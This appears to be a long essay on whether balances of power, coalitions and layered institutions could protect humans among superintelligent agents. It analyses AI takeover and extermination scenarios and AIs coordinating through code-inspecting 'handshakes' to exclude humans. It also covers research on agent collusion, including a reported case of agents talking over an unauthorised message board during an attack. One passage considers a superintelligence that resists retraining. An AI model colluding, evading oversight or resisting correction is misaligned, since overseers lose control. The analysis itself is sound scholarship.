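All these safeguards depend on people knowing when to use them. Rost argues that theories of good government assume *cognitive comparability*, meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. To see what happens without that similarity, he imagines a superintelligence that has authority only in a narrow domain. People can suspend or dissolve it, and they must regularly reauthorise it. He also assumes that it tries to do its job.

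He compares this with a central bank. The bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its officials, compare inflation with the target and replace the bank's leaders, so one check can fail while the others work. The checks on a superintelligence all require people to judge whether the superintelligence is performing well, and if they can't, the checks fail together. As with Sandberg's ten barriers, adding more checks helps little if they all share one weakness.

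Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access to it. Better tools might reveal the first kind, but they would not enable people to follow the second. People could instead judge a superintelligence by its results, but it could influence the measures they use, and they may not know what would have happened without it. People will probably find out if a Sysop fails to prevent a murder. But if it refuses to let a chemist mix two substances because the product might become a weapon, she can't easily check whether it was right without making the product.

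Rost thinks better institutions might limit a superintelligence's scope and stop one failure from spreading. He does not think they can solve the problem of domination, because it comes from the difference in ability and not from a faulty rule. One objection is that he takes his standards from democratic and republican theory, so a superintelligence was bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results by the same standards. This shows that the standards can distinguish between institutions, but someone who cares only about safety could still reject them.

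Posthumans might remedy this by enhancing themselves until they understood the Sysop, a possibility Rost doesn't consider. But this turns Fehlinger's point into a dilemma. If the clients together can outthink the Sysop, they can correct it, but a malicious coalition might also be able to defeat it. If the Sysop always stays far enough ahead to stop every coalition, its honest clients can't check it.

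The dilemma is less severe where checking is much easier than inventing. A student can verify a mathematical proof she could never have found, and weaker minds might verify a small guard with a few mechanical rules before anyone switched it on. Rost suggests restricting a superintelligence's authority to areas where people can judge the results. Preventing nuclear explosions might qualify, since everyone would notice a failure, but deciding whether the computations inside a polis amount to suffering would not.

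## Does a balance among very unequal agents last, and whom does it protect?

A balance of power avoids creating an authority that nobody can remove, because every power has rivals able to resist it. But one power might eventually defeat the rest and rule alone, or the strong might restrain one another for ever while they all rob and enslave the weak. In the late eighteenth century, for example, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a fairly even balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland.

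### How much a lead in force is worth

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Hirshleifer (1995) studied rivals who can seize and defend resources with no higher authority to stop them. Each divides its effort between producing from the resources it holds and fighting to gain or keep them. Hirshleifer called this anarchy and regarded it as a spontaneous but fragile order. It can turn into a hierarchy, or dissolve into what he called "amorphy", in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them, as with fish feeding in the open sea.

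A formula in such models converts force into success. If two rivals have forces *F*₁ and *F*₂, the first wins with probability

*F*₁ᵐ ÷ (*F*₁ᵐ + *F*₂ᵐ).

The exponent *m* measures *decisiveness*, or how strongly an advantage in force affects the result. A rival with twice the force wins two times in three if *m* is 1, and eight times in nine if *m* is 3.

| Advantage in force | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 3 |
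|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 89% |
| 10 to 1 | 76% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9999% |

Decisiveness is different from the offence-defence balance. A wall that makes one defender worth five attackers helps whoever is behind it, including the stronger side, whereas a low exponent helps the weaker side whether it is attacking or defending.

Hirshleifer concluded that anarchy can last only if decisiveness is low enough and every rival's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Suppose two powers spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, and each year they divide everything again according to the formula. If the decisiveness exponent *m* is 0.5, a lead of 4 to 1 shrinks to 2 to 1 after a year and to about 1.4 to 1 after two. If *m* is 2, a lead of only 10 per cent grows to about 21 to 1 in five years. The dividing line is an exponent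 of 1, at which a lead stays the same.

A low exponent can support a durable balance when agents divide territory, but it can still allow a massacre of the weak when the winner takes everything and deletes the loser. At an exponent of 0.5, an upload with a thousandth of her rival's force has a 3 per cent chance of winning. If the two are dividing territory, she might keep 3 per cent of it, which is a large share for someone so weak, but if the winner takes everything, she has a 97 per cent chance of dying.

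The condition about income becomes harder to meet as the number of powers grows. In a standard model, equal powers can seize anything that the others produce, so each devotes part of its resources to arms. With two powers, that fraction is *m*/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the model's exponent, so it is a third if *m* is 0.5 and half if *m* is 1. With ten powers and *m* at 0.5, it rises to 82 per cent. If a mind needs a fifth of its resources to keep running, two such powers can coexist but ten can't. Adding rivals, which Brin's scheme relies on, could therefore make a balance less stable unless something protects most property from seizure. Humans might fall below the minimum first, since they need food, land and a breathable atmosphere, and have little to spare for arms.

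All of these results use the ratio between the two forces. In an earlier note, Hirshleifer pointed out that this is only one of two families of formulas, and that economists had ignored the other, in which success depends on the difference. The choice matters for agents that grow quickly, because if the difference decides, two rivals who grow at the same rate can go from an uncertain contest to one that the weaker has almost no chance of winning. Suppose each extra unit of force multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7. A power with two units then has a 73 per cent chance against a power with one. If both grow tenfold, the ratio is still 2 to 1, but the difference is now ten units and the odds are about 22,000 to 1. Nobody knows which family would better describe war between posthumans.

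### Fast growth and surprise attacks

If ten equal powers each double in strength every two months, and one then finds a way to double every month, it will be as strong as the other nine combined after a little over six months. After a year it will be seven times as strong as they are. The nine must copy its method or combine against it before it overtakes them. Human governments often take longer than six months to agree on a treaty, although minds that think faster could presumably negotiate faster.

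Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), gives several reasons to expect that rivals would have enough time. Turning a discovery into power takes a while. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and even then the United States did not control the world. Rivals can often make the same discovery from shared scientific knowledge. They also need only enough strength to resist, which is usually easier to get than enough to conquer. Some may work in secret, so the leader would not know whom to attack. Finally, the leader's progress may eventually slow, which would let the others catch up.

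These arguments show that a lead doesn't guarantee victory, but they give less support to the claim that a balance would last. About six and a half years passed between the discovery of fission and the first atomic bomb. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than we do would need about two and a half days if thinking were the only obstacle. Building factories and running experiments would take longer, but a workforce that copies itself could shorten those delays too. Because a conqueror needs only one such discovery to work, the risk to a balance grows with each new one, as it does in Yudkowsky's deck of cards.

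A surprise attack can end a balance even between equals. Suppose two equal powers each own half of everything and a war would destroy 40 per cent of the total. Suppose also that whoever strikes first fights with twice the effective force. If the exponent is 1, the attacker can expect two-thirds of the remaining 60 per cent, or 40 per cent of the original total, which is less than the 50 per cent it keeps in peace. But a power that waits and is attacked can expect only 20 per cent, so it should strike if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival is about to. Fear of being attacked may then be enough to make either power strike. If the exponent is 3, the attacker can expect 53 per cent, which is more than it has in peace, so both powers have a reason to strike even if neither fears an attack.

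The threat of retaliation can remove this incentive. Nuclear submarines made a first strike less attractive during the Cold War because nobody could be sure of destroying them all. Hidden backups and weapons might protect uploads in the same way. But an unmodified human cannot keep a spare body, and nothing humans could do after losing is likely to deter an AI.

The historical record is mixed. The political scientist Rendall (2022) writes that states seeking dominance "have been repeatedly defeated", but also that risk-taking aggressors such as Napoleonic France and Hitler's Germany play a leading role in international politics. Millions of people died in the wars that defeated them. If the weapons had been able to kill everyone, there might have been no one left to benefit from the aggressor's defeat.

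### Why a stable coalition leaves out the weakest

When there are three or more powers, the outcome also depends on who joins whom. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008) modelled this in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. In the majority-rule version, any coalition with more than half of a group's total strength can eliminate everyone else in the group without any loss to itself. Each survivor benefits from a larger share of the remaining power, so each prefers fewer partners. Nobody can make a binding promise, so members of a winning coalition may turn on each other next.

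Three agents with strengths 3, 4 and 5 would leave one another alone, even if none of them were kind or trustworthy. Any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger partner would then have more than half the remaining strength and could eliminate the weaker one. For example, if 3 and 4 eliminated 5, 4 could then eliminate 3. Knowing this, 3 would refuse to join, and the weaker partner in any other pair would refuse for the same reason.

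Being the strongest doesn't guarantee survival either. If an agent of strength 10 joins the three, the total is 22 and the original three hold a majority with 12. They can safely eliminate the newcomer because they know their group will be stable afterwards. Supporters of a balance hope that rivals will treat a would-be tyrant this way. But if the newcomer had a strength of 13, it would have a majority by itself and could eliminate the other three.

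If the newcomer instead has a strength of 0.01, the original three again have a majority and are stable without it. Each gets a slightly larger share if they eliminate it, so they do. Joining a smaller coalition wouldn't save the newcomer either. If 4 and 5 kept it and eliminated 3, for example, 5 would be stronger than the other two combined and would eliminate them both.

A weak agent can survive if its strength determines whether a stronger agent has a majority. If two agents have strengths of 5 and 5.005, the stronger has a slight majority and can eliminate the other. With a third agent of strength 0.01, neither large agent has a majority alone. The agent of 5.005 would eliminate the small one if it could, but it needs help from the agent of 5, which refuses because it would be the next victim. The small agent won't help eliminate either large one, because it would then be alone with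 the other, so all three are stable. Humans might be safe for a while in the same position between two almost equal superintelligences. But if the stronger superintelligence grew by only 0.2 per cent more than the others, it would have a majority and humans would lose this protection.

The weak agent in the earlier example loses because, in the model, eliminating it uses up none of the others' strength. It has about 0.08 per cent of the total strength, so the others have very little to gain. If eliminating it used up 0.1 per cent of everything they had, they would do better to leave it alone. This is the most hopeful feature of the model for humans, since even weak people can sometimes make attackers lose more than they gain.

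Binding promises would change the result, but not necessarily in favour of the weak. If 3 and 4 could promise never to attack each other, they could eliminate 5 and increase their shares from 25 and 33 per cent to 43 and 57 per cent. The mistrust that kept all three alive would no longer protect 5. The three could also promise to spare the agent of strength 0.01, but it would have to offer them something in return. An agent that expects to become weak should therefore seek such promises while others still need it, which for humans dealing with AIs would mean before the AIs are stronger than everyone else.

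### A coalition without mammals

Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, asked on Twitter for the strongest arguments against a future in which many people have powerful AI and a balance of power keeps the law enforceable. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences could coordinate by making "logical handshakes" or building systems they all trusted. In a logical handshake, two programs inspect each other's code to confirm that each will cooperate if the other does. Yudkowsky thought that minds able to do this would form a natural coalition that excluded mammals, so that "there's a balance of power among them, but not with us in it".

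In the coalition model, the agents exclude the weakest member even without handshakes, so Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on superintelligences being unusually good at cooperating. Handshakes might make some superintelligences less safe, because a majority could bind itself together and eliminate the others, as the agents with strengths 3 and 4 would eliminate the one with strength 5. So it is far from obvious that all the superintelligences would end up on the same side. But a human ally with a strength of 0.01 would be little use to a superintelligence that was about to lose.

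D'Angelo compared the superintelligences to prosecutors and defence lawyers, who share a jargon and deal with each other more often than with the citizens they represent, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that "Lawyers combined cannot casually exterminate nonlawyers." Soldiers and police would be a better comparison, since together they could overpower everyone else and usually don't. But they grow up among civilians, have civilian families and rely on civilians for food, while an AI might have no similar ties to humans.

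D'Angelo also thought that the AIs would not want to exterminate people. Yudkowsky said that nobody had solved the problem of building even one AI with such values, and gave three reasons why a coalition of AIs indifferent to people might kill everyone. Humans could build new superintelligences that would compete with it. It might make the Earth uninhabitable through enormous projects, such as boiling the oceans to cool its computers. It could also use the atoms in human bodies.

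None of these reasons makes killing necessary. D'Angelo argued that it would be easier to stop humans from building rivals than to kill them all, and that a coalition capable of boiling the oceans could probably preserve humanity too. He doubted that atoms would be scarce. Another participant, David Xu, answered that if the difference in power is large enough, the easiest way to stop an opponent is to destroy it. D'Angelo said he might kill an ant in his house but wouldn't waste time killing all the ants outside.

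The comparison with ants depends on whether humans live somewhere the AIs want to use. Some builders destroy ant nests, without wishing the ants any harm, because they want to put a house there. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so AIs that had spread throughout the Solar System could leave us all of that light and lose almost nothing. If AIs that had not yet left the Earth did the same, they would give up most of what they could reach. Humans would therefore be in the greatest danger before the AIs spread beyond the Earth.

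Yudkowsky added that an AI that cared noticeably about human happiness could use very few resources to upload everyone and run them on a computer the size of a basketball. He thought nobody knew how to give an AI even that preference. If he is right, it doesn't help that protecting humans would take so few resources, because an AI that doesn't care about us at all has no reason to use even those.

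Different goals might still lead some AIs to protect humans. Wu imagines a world in which AIs first use humans as slaves and later have no use for them. Even there, he thinks extermination is much less likely with several AIs than with one. An AI might block an extermination that would help a competitor more than itself. This motive protects humans only as long as the benefits would be unequal. If three AIs can divide humans' land and energy among themselves in proportion to their strength, none has to worry about falling behind. The motive also doesn't prevent slavery, since AIs that block one another's massacres might each keep human slaves.

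An AI that cared about humans would protect them better. Suppose the agent of strength 3 will fight the others if they attack humans. If 4 and 5 destroy it, 4 will be left alone with the stronger 5, so 4 has a strong reason to leave humans in peace. One friendly power can be enough if the others can't safely do without it. But if 4 and 5 can make a logical handshake, they may eliminate 3 and then the humans. If each of three superintelligences independently has a 10 per cent chance of caring about humans, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent. If their builders all use the same flawed method, the chance may be little better than 10 per cent.

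Hanson's argument that AIs will need property law among themselves gives humans another possible defence. Logical handshakes, in which AIs enforce agreements by inspecting each other's code, weaken this argument because AIs that can use them may not need courts that are open to humans. The argument is stronger if AIs can't be sure that the code they are shown is the code actually running.

Humans might also survive as useful partners. Even a worker who is worse than an AI at everything can have a job if the AI's time is more valuable elsewhere. Economists call this *comparative advantage*, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that a person can live on. If the land needed to feed one worker could power a computer that does ten times the work, an employer would gain by replacing the worker and using the land to power the computer. Hirshleifer's minimum income therefore matters here too. People who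 own enough land or machines could live on the proceeds, but their safety would then depend on property rights rather than on being useful.

Researchers have only begun to study whether today's AI agents restrain one another or help one another break rules. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board while attacking the company Hugging Face. *Colosseum* (2026), which cites that report, proposes a way to measure collusion. The researchers give a group of agents a shared objective and calculate how the result would have changed if a suspected subgroup had acted differently. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) sets out tests of whether collusion outlasts its original cause. One agent is supposed to accept a partner's work only after seeing a complete record, but the record is too long to send. Once the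 agent has learned to accept the work anyway for a reward, the researchers stop the reward, replace the partner or fix the channel so that the full record can be sent. If collusion stopped with the reward, better incentives might be enough to prevent it. These experiments use agents far weaker than the superintelligences that Yudkowsky and D'Angelo discussed. Agents that run on copies of one model are also not independent rivals, because they share the same training and many of the same flaws, and so may all overlook the same offence or all join in.

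### Poland and Qin

In 1772 Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria feared that Russia's gains would make it too strong. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement in which all three powers would take land from Poland, which lost nearly a third of its territory. Poland adopted a new constitution in 1791 to strengthen its government, and Russia invaded the following year. Prussia had signed a defensive alliance with Poland in 1790, but in 1793 it joined Russia in taking more Polish land. In 1795 the three powers divided what was left. Poland did not regain independence until 1918.

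The partitions of Poland show that rivals can preserve a balance among themselves by dividing a weak neighbour. None of the three powers, Russia, Prussia and Austria, wanted another to take all of Poland, which is the kind of motive Wu hopes would protect humans, but they agreed to share it. Prussia's broken promise also shows that an alliance gives little protection to a weaker party that cannot enforce it.

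Other weak countries did better. In 1815 the great powers recognised Switzerland's permanent neutrality, partly because each preferred a neutral Switzerland to one controlled by a rival. So the safety of the weak depends partly on whether the strong gain more by dividing what the weak have or by keeping one another out of it. AIs could probably divide energy and computer hardware more easily than the three monarchs divided farmland.

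The comparison with Poland may be too hopeful. The three monarchs wanted taxpayers and soldiers, so most Poles lived on as their subjects and could later rebel, but a superintelligence might want the land without the people. The comparison may also be too gloomy, because Poland's political system made the country unusually easy to control. Under the *liberum veto*, a single member of parliament could block all its decisions, and foreign governments could bribe a member to do so. Humans might avoid such an obvious weakness.

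In ancient China, the balance failed even among the strong. Qin was the most dangerous of the seven large states of the Warring States period, and the others formed several coalitions against it. One drove back Qin's army in 247 BC. But the allies distrusted one another, and Qin used bribes and separate agreements to divide them. Between 230 and 221 BC it conquered Han, Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and finally Qi, which had stayed out of the fighting while the others fell and surrendered almost without resistance.

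Like an AI that leaves others to punish a thief, Qi avoided the losses of each war, but the danger grew with every state that Qin absorbed. A balance can last for more than two centuries and then disappear in less than ten years, as this one did, so a long peace among posthumans would not show that their balance was safe.

Qin's own rule lasted only until 207 BC, when rebellions brought it down. The empire depended on conscripts and officials, some of whom joined the rebels. An AI that ruled through copies of itself would have less reason to fear that they would turn against it, so its rule might be more secure than Qin's. It might also be able to redesign itself within weeks, hide a backup of its government and read its allies' intentions in their code, none of which Qin could do. Two cases from thousands of years of history are enough to show that these failures are possible, but not to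 estimate how often they would happen among posthumans.

### Losing influence without a fight

The weak can lose everything even if nobody attacks them and no power becomes dominant. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that small improvements in AI could slowly deprive humans of influence over the economy, culture and government. All three serve human interests partly because they need people to work, buy, vote, create and obey. As AIs take over these roles, the pressure to respond to what people want weakens. The changes also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on changing laws, and AI-made media can persuade people to accept the changes.

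A government that gets 80 per cent of its revenue from human workers has to take a general strike seriously. If it gets 2 per cent from them and the rest from automated companies, it can wait for the strikers to run out of money. The workers still have the legal right to strike, but striking no longer gives them any power.

A balance among the strong could make this happen faster. As Hendrycks argued, competition between companies and between armies favours AIs that replace people, so each power may have to replace people to keep up, even if its leaders would rather not.

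People would still start with some advantages, since they own the companies, make the laws and can see much of the change coming. They might tax automated companies heavily and give every citizen a share of the profits. AIs could also help them notice a loss of influence and organise against it. But shares and votes have value only as long as those who control the machines honour them. On this argument, people have a limited time to act and no obvious sign of when it will end.

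A further argument, made in 2026, is that the first superintelligence would end the balance that democracy depends on, even if it belonged to a democratic country and was perfectly *aligned*, meaning that it reliably did what its controllers intended. Suppose DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds one, and the head of the project decides to seize power. The superintelligence could defeat the army if the president sent it, and DARPA could refuse an order from Congress to hand over control, so democracy would survive only if whoever controlled the superintelligence allowed it to.

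This conclusion is too strong if, as Wu expects, the first superintelligence isn't much more powerful than its nearest competitors. The argument allows that a balance might survive if AI improves slowly, control over each generation is widely spread, and no new generation can defeat all the copies of the one before. If a thousand copies of a new AI are each ten times as strong as an older AI, people who together control 20,000 older copies could still resist them. But spreading control this widely also gives many more people the chance to release an aggressor.

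The other possibility is a superintelligence that protects democracy itself and refuses any order to violate people's liberties. It would have to resist retraining, since otherwise whoever controlled the training could remove its objections. Its builders would therefore have to define democracy correctly the first time. A mistake could be as permanent as the 1700 enforcer's belief that people can be property.

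## Common rules with many enforcers or many communities

A superintelligence that protected democracy would let people make most of their own laws and enforce only a few itself. This mixes two of the models, since one power controls the use of force while many communities make rules. Other mixtures also divide that control among several powers. They differ in who makes the rules, who can compel others to obey them, and who can leave.

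### One set of rules beneath many communities

Communities with "Sysop skins" would set their own rules on top of the Sysop. Yudkowsky expected volition, or what people want, to be the main force in such a world, much as gravity is in ours. The Sysop would protect "pedestrians", people who choose to remain human. He wrote that pedestrians are slow but have rights, and that nobody may run them over.

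The philosopher Robert Nozick described a similar structure in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that any one society could be best for everybody, so he proposed a *framework for utopia*, in which people form whatever communities they like and nobody may force others to join or stay. The framework is libertarian, but a community within it may be communist or puritanical. A central authority settles disputes between communities, prevents invasions and enforces the right to leave.

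Nozick thought free movement would make communities treat their members well, because a member who gets less than she contributes can accept a better offer elsewhere. But free movement protects only people whom other communities want. Suppose an upload adds 100 units a year to any polis she joins, while an unmodified human adds one and needs five to live. Every polis will compete for the upload, but none has a selfish reason to admit the human, so he can use his right to leave only if he owns somewhere to go. Yudkowsky's Minimum Living Space would give even latecomers a place to live, though they might have to live there alone.

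The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a world of small, varied nations in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), which opens with the liberal rule that people may do as they like if they harm nobody. The blog Survey & Range describes Archipelago as an extension of this rule from individuals to nations, and counts Nozick's utopia among its predecessors. Alexander added a world body called UniGov that can overrule the nations. According to Unifixion's *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, UniGov's one narrow task is to make every society respect the right of exit. The article warns that without this right, some societies could practise slavery or oppress minorities.

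| Proposal | Who makes the rules | Who holds the force | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop skins | Each community, within the Sysop's limits | The Sysop | Anyone can leave a community, but nobody can leave the Sysop |
| Nozick's framework | Each community | A central authority that protects the framework | Any adult, unless perhaps she owes her community something |
| Archipelago | Each nation | UniGov, when a nation denies the right of exit | Anyone can leave a nation |

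UniGov must be stronger than any nation, or a nation could close its borders. Layered proposals therefore depend on one final enforcer and have the same main danger as the Sysop. In the discussion of *why i think archipelago is the worst post on slate star*, an attack on Alexander's essay, one contributor treats the secession of California or Texas as a step towards Archipelago. But an independent Texas would resemble one of Alexander's nations only if some other power could still force it to let people leave.

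### Children who have never heard of the right to leave

Suppose a polis raises a thousand children who do not know that anywhere else exists. The gate is open and unguarded, but none of them ever leaves. An outsider could not tell by counting departures whether the children prefer home or do not know about other places.

A Sysop that only blocks forbidden acts would do nothing here, because nobody has committed one. Yudkowsky did not discuss children born later to people who refused the Sysop's offer of uploading. Nozick wrote that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, and admitted that their own community might consider it important to keep this from them, but he did not say how to resolve the conflict.

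The common authority could send a messenger to every child at the age of ten, but that helps only if the child doesn't already fear what the messenger describes. A passage about Romani law on Slate Star Codex explains how a community can make leaving unthinkable. Members consider all outsiders unclean, because outsiders don't know the community's purity rules and so can't obey them. Since no member would want to live among outsiders, the community's court can enforce its judgments just by threatening expulsion. A child raised this way might take the messenger's description of the outside world as a warning.

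The authority could go further and require schooling. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the court had heard from only one of the three children in the case. Compulsory schooling or a compulsory year outside would give children a much more informed choice, but it could also end the community. If a community that would otherwise keep its size lost 30 per cent of each generation, about 17 per cent of it would remain after five generations. Some people would see this decline as proof that the children had been captives, and others would see it as the destruction of a culture.

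Software parents, unlike Amish parents, can design a child who will never want to leave. She could hear about every other polis, spend a year in one and still come home. To prevent parents from doing this, the common layer would need a rule about which minds people may create, and to enforce it someone would have to judge whether a child's wish is her own or her designers'.

Even leaving is harder to define for an upload. If her polis keeps a backup from the day before she goes and starts it running again, one version of her has escaped and another hasn't. She needs control over her own copies, and the authority must be able to search the community's memory for them. An authority would therefore need more than minimal powers to guarantee a meaningful right to leave, which would include information, a place to live, control of one's copies and limits on how parents design minds.

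### Can protectors compete?

Nozick also explained how a single enforcer might arise without anyone planning it. He imagined people with no government who pay agencies to protect them. When customers of two agencies quarrel and each agency supports its own, he thought one of three things would happen:

- One agency usually wins the fights, and the loser's customers switch to it.
- Each agency wins near its own base, and people move or switch until each controls a territory.
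- The agencies are evenly matched, grow tired of fighting and agree to obey a common judge.

In all three cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system. In the first case, an agency with 400 customers that loses a tenth of them every year has 39 left after 22 years. Customers have more reason to leave a second-best protector than a second-best baker, because the protector may lose when they need it, while the baker's bread still feeds them.

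A few independents may refuse to join the dominant agency. Nozick argued that the agency may stop them from punishing its customers by unreliable methods, but must compensate them for being less able to defend themselves. The cheapest way to compensate them is usually to protect them too, which makes the agency a minimal state. A posthuman superintelligence might sincerely regard a human jury as barely more reliable than a coin toss. By Nozick's reasoning, it could then forbid humans to enforce their own verdicts and offer them protection in exchange, which they would have no way to check.

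The economist David Friedman, who defended private protection in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), rejects the conclusion that one agency must take charge. Fighting is expensive and agencies want profits, so he expects each pair to agree on a private court before any dispute arises. Different pairs may choose different courts, and even different laws. A hundred agencies form 4,950 pairs, and no single organisation has to judge all their disputes. Nozick would call such a network one legal system, but Friedman sees it as a set of contracts with no central authority.

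Friedman accepted that his answer depends on the number of agencies. Two or three could conspire to become a government. If there were 10,000, the customers of any group that tried to do so could hire other agencies to protect them. He guessed that the number would be closer to 10,000 than to three, because he thought a police force serving a million people was far too large to be efficient.

Nobody knows how large an efficient agency would be among posthumans. A guard that has studied a billion attacks may recognise the next one much sooner than a guard that has studied a thousand, which would favour the largest agency. Software is also easy to copy, so 10,000 agencies might all use the same excellent guard. If its maker had given it a hidden loyalty, customers would have no trustworthy agency to switch to. Friedman's reply therefore works only if there are many independent guard designs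 as well as many companies. It also does little for a person who cannot pay, whereas Nozick at least requires the dominant agency to compensate independents.

### Treaties and jointly controlled guards

Powers that do not sell protection could still uphold common rules through a treaty that lets them inspect one another. If ten equal powers agree to stop growing and one secretly doubles its strength every month, the other nine have little more than three months to discover the breach and stop it before that power is stronger than all of them combined.

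Smaller weapons make inspection harder. Peterson and colleagues observe that satellites can provide useful evidence about nuclear weapons, but that a few people in a small laboratory could prepare a biological attack. They add that a large illegal drug trade survives present levels of surveillance. A treaty against weapons this small would need monitoring almost everywhere, so it matters who controls the recordings.

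Their cautionary example is Thinthread, a monitoring system that William Binney started while he was a senior official at the US National Security Agency. It encrypted information about individuals so that nobody could read it unless a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency dropped Thinthread shortly before the attacks of September 2001, and eventually adopted a similar system without these protections. It could do this because it owned the system. If several rival powers had owned it jointly, any of them might have refused to give up the protections. This is a good reason to share control, but sharing works only while the other owners are strong enough for their refusal to matter.

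A member can also withdraw. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three-fifths as much battleship tonnage as Britain or the United States. In 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Two years would be an enormous head start for a mind that can double its strength every month. A treaty against weapons that could kill everyone can hardly let members leave with two years' notice, but if members can never leave, they have accepted an authority they cannot remove.

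Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a less formal arrangement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). States would threaten to sabotage any project to seize dominance with AI, deterring one another from attempting it. The rule would need no common court or police, since every rival could enforce it. But rivals would have to detect the project and reach it in time, and a finished superintelligence might prevent either.

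### A constitution for four actors

In *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), the common rules are a constitution. The paper treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies, but does not claim that they are conscious or should be legal persons. It counts an AI system as an actor if others must arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. A program that decides which job applicants get an interview can meet this test.

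One proposal follows James Madison in dividing authority between central and local bodies. Central institutions would audit AI systems, maintain public AI infrastructure and perhaps forbid AIs from deciding criminal sentences or asylum claims. Local communities could refuse to have an AI system in their area, and an AI's authority to make decisions would expire unless renewed. Power would move to the centre when AI advanced quickly enough to endanger everyone, and back to local bodies when central rules became too rigid. The proposal warns that badly run versions could create many committees that decide little.

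Legislatures and courts would make the rules, and the state would hold most of the physical force. Communities could keep an AI out but could not leave the constitution. The proposed checks on AI include bans, nationalisation and kill switches, all of which require the AI to be weaker than whoever uses them. The analysis is limited to liberal democracies with market economies, and for those countries the plan is sensible as long as humans keep control of the army and the electricity. It doesn't explain how to restrain a posthuman who controls both.

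Counting AI as one actor also obscures a question the paper leaves open, which is whether different AI systems will use power in similar ways or become several types with different interests. If they have different interests, some AIs may check others. If they are alike and also run the companies and ministries, as they would if the argument about gradual disempowerment is right, three of the four actors may in practice be one.

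### A share large enough to accept

Rules are easier to uphold if hardly anyone gains by breaking them. Drexler has argued that advanced AI could increase wealth so much that most groups would prefer an agreement to a fight over who gets everything. He calls this *Paretotopian*, after Pareto-preferred changes, which leave nobody worse off.

Suppose two equal powers own one unit each, and each values every doubling of its wealth equally. A new technology will increase the total. They can divide the new total equally or fight for all of it, and the loser keeps only the one unit it has now.

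| New total | Share under the agreement | Winner's wealth after a war | Chance of winning needed to prefer war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 37% |
| 2 million | 1 million | 2 million | 95% |
| 2 billion | 1 billion | 2 billion | 97% |

In the first row, the agreement is worth 0.58 of a doubling and victory is worth 1.58, so a power should fight if its chance of winning exceeds 0.58 ÷ 1.58, or 37 per cent. When the total is two million, the agreement is worth almost 20 doublings and victory adds only one more. Drexler is right that abundance can turn rivals who would have fought into partners.

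The last two rows also show a weakness, because no realistic amount of wealth can make up for a large enough shift in power. Making the total a thousand times larger raises the threshold only from 95 to 97 per cent. If one power later grows until it is 99 per cent sure of winning, it will prefer war to an equal division unless the technology has increased wealth by a factor of about 10³⁰.

An unequal bargain can last longer. If the weaker power accepts 1 per cent of the two million, it gets 20,000 units, which is still 20,000 times what it had. The stronger power already has 99 per cent, so it should attack only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure of winning. Those who expect to become weak may therefore do better with a small share than with a fair one.

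All of this assumes that each extra unit of wealth matters less than the one before. A mind that values every unit equally would reject an equal division if its chance of winning a war were above one half. Even this mind would keep the 99-to-1 bargain if a war would destroy 2 per cent of everything, because winning would leave it with 98 per cent instead of 99.

An agreement survives a shift in power if the party that has become stronger would still lose by breaking it. The weaker party should receive its share early, along with defences that the other cannot switch off, because the stronger party may not keep a promise to deliver later. It also helps if other powers would treat an attack on one party as a threat to themselves.

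Space resources suit such a bargain because, as Peterson and colleagues point out, they have no owners who would resist a division. The bargain reduces the need for force but still requires some. In a passage they quote, Drexler made his one-time division depend on active shields that protect people from aggression and theft.

### A balance of power or a singleton?

Suppose ten powers sign a treaty that none of them can leave, and jointly run guards that prevent aggression and stop any polis from torturing its inhabitants. By Bostrom's definition, this arrangement is a singleton if nothing can threaten its supremacy and it controls matters such as taxes and territory. A treaty that only bans a few weapons would probably not qualify. For AI, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues favour an arrangement between these two, with international agreement on existential risks and basic rights, and many overlapping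 authorities for everything else.

Calling both this treaty and the Sysop singletons obscures how differently they can fail. A Sysop can turn on everyone just by changing its own mind. The treaty guards can do so only if enough of their owners agree, but disagreement among the owners may also delay the response to a spreading plague.

If we instead call the treaty a balance of power, we overlook the people outside it. The ten members can restrain one another, but a small polis with no vote cannot resist even one of them, so the treaty is as hard for its inhabitants to escape as a Sysop.

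Such a polis can learn more from the voting rule than from either label. If sending in the guards takes seven of the ten members' votes, the polis needs four members on its side to block an unjust attack. If every member has a veto, it needs only one, but a single member could then also stop the guards from acting against a polis full of torturers.
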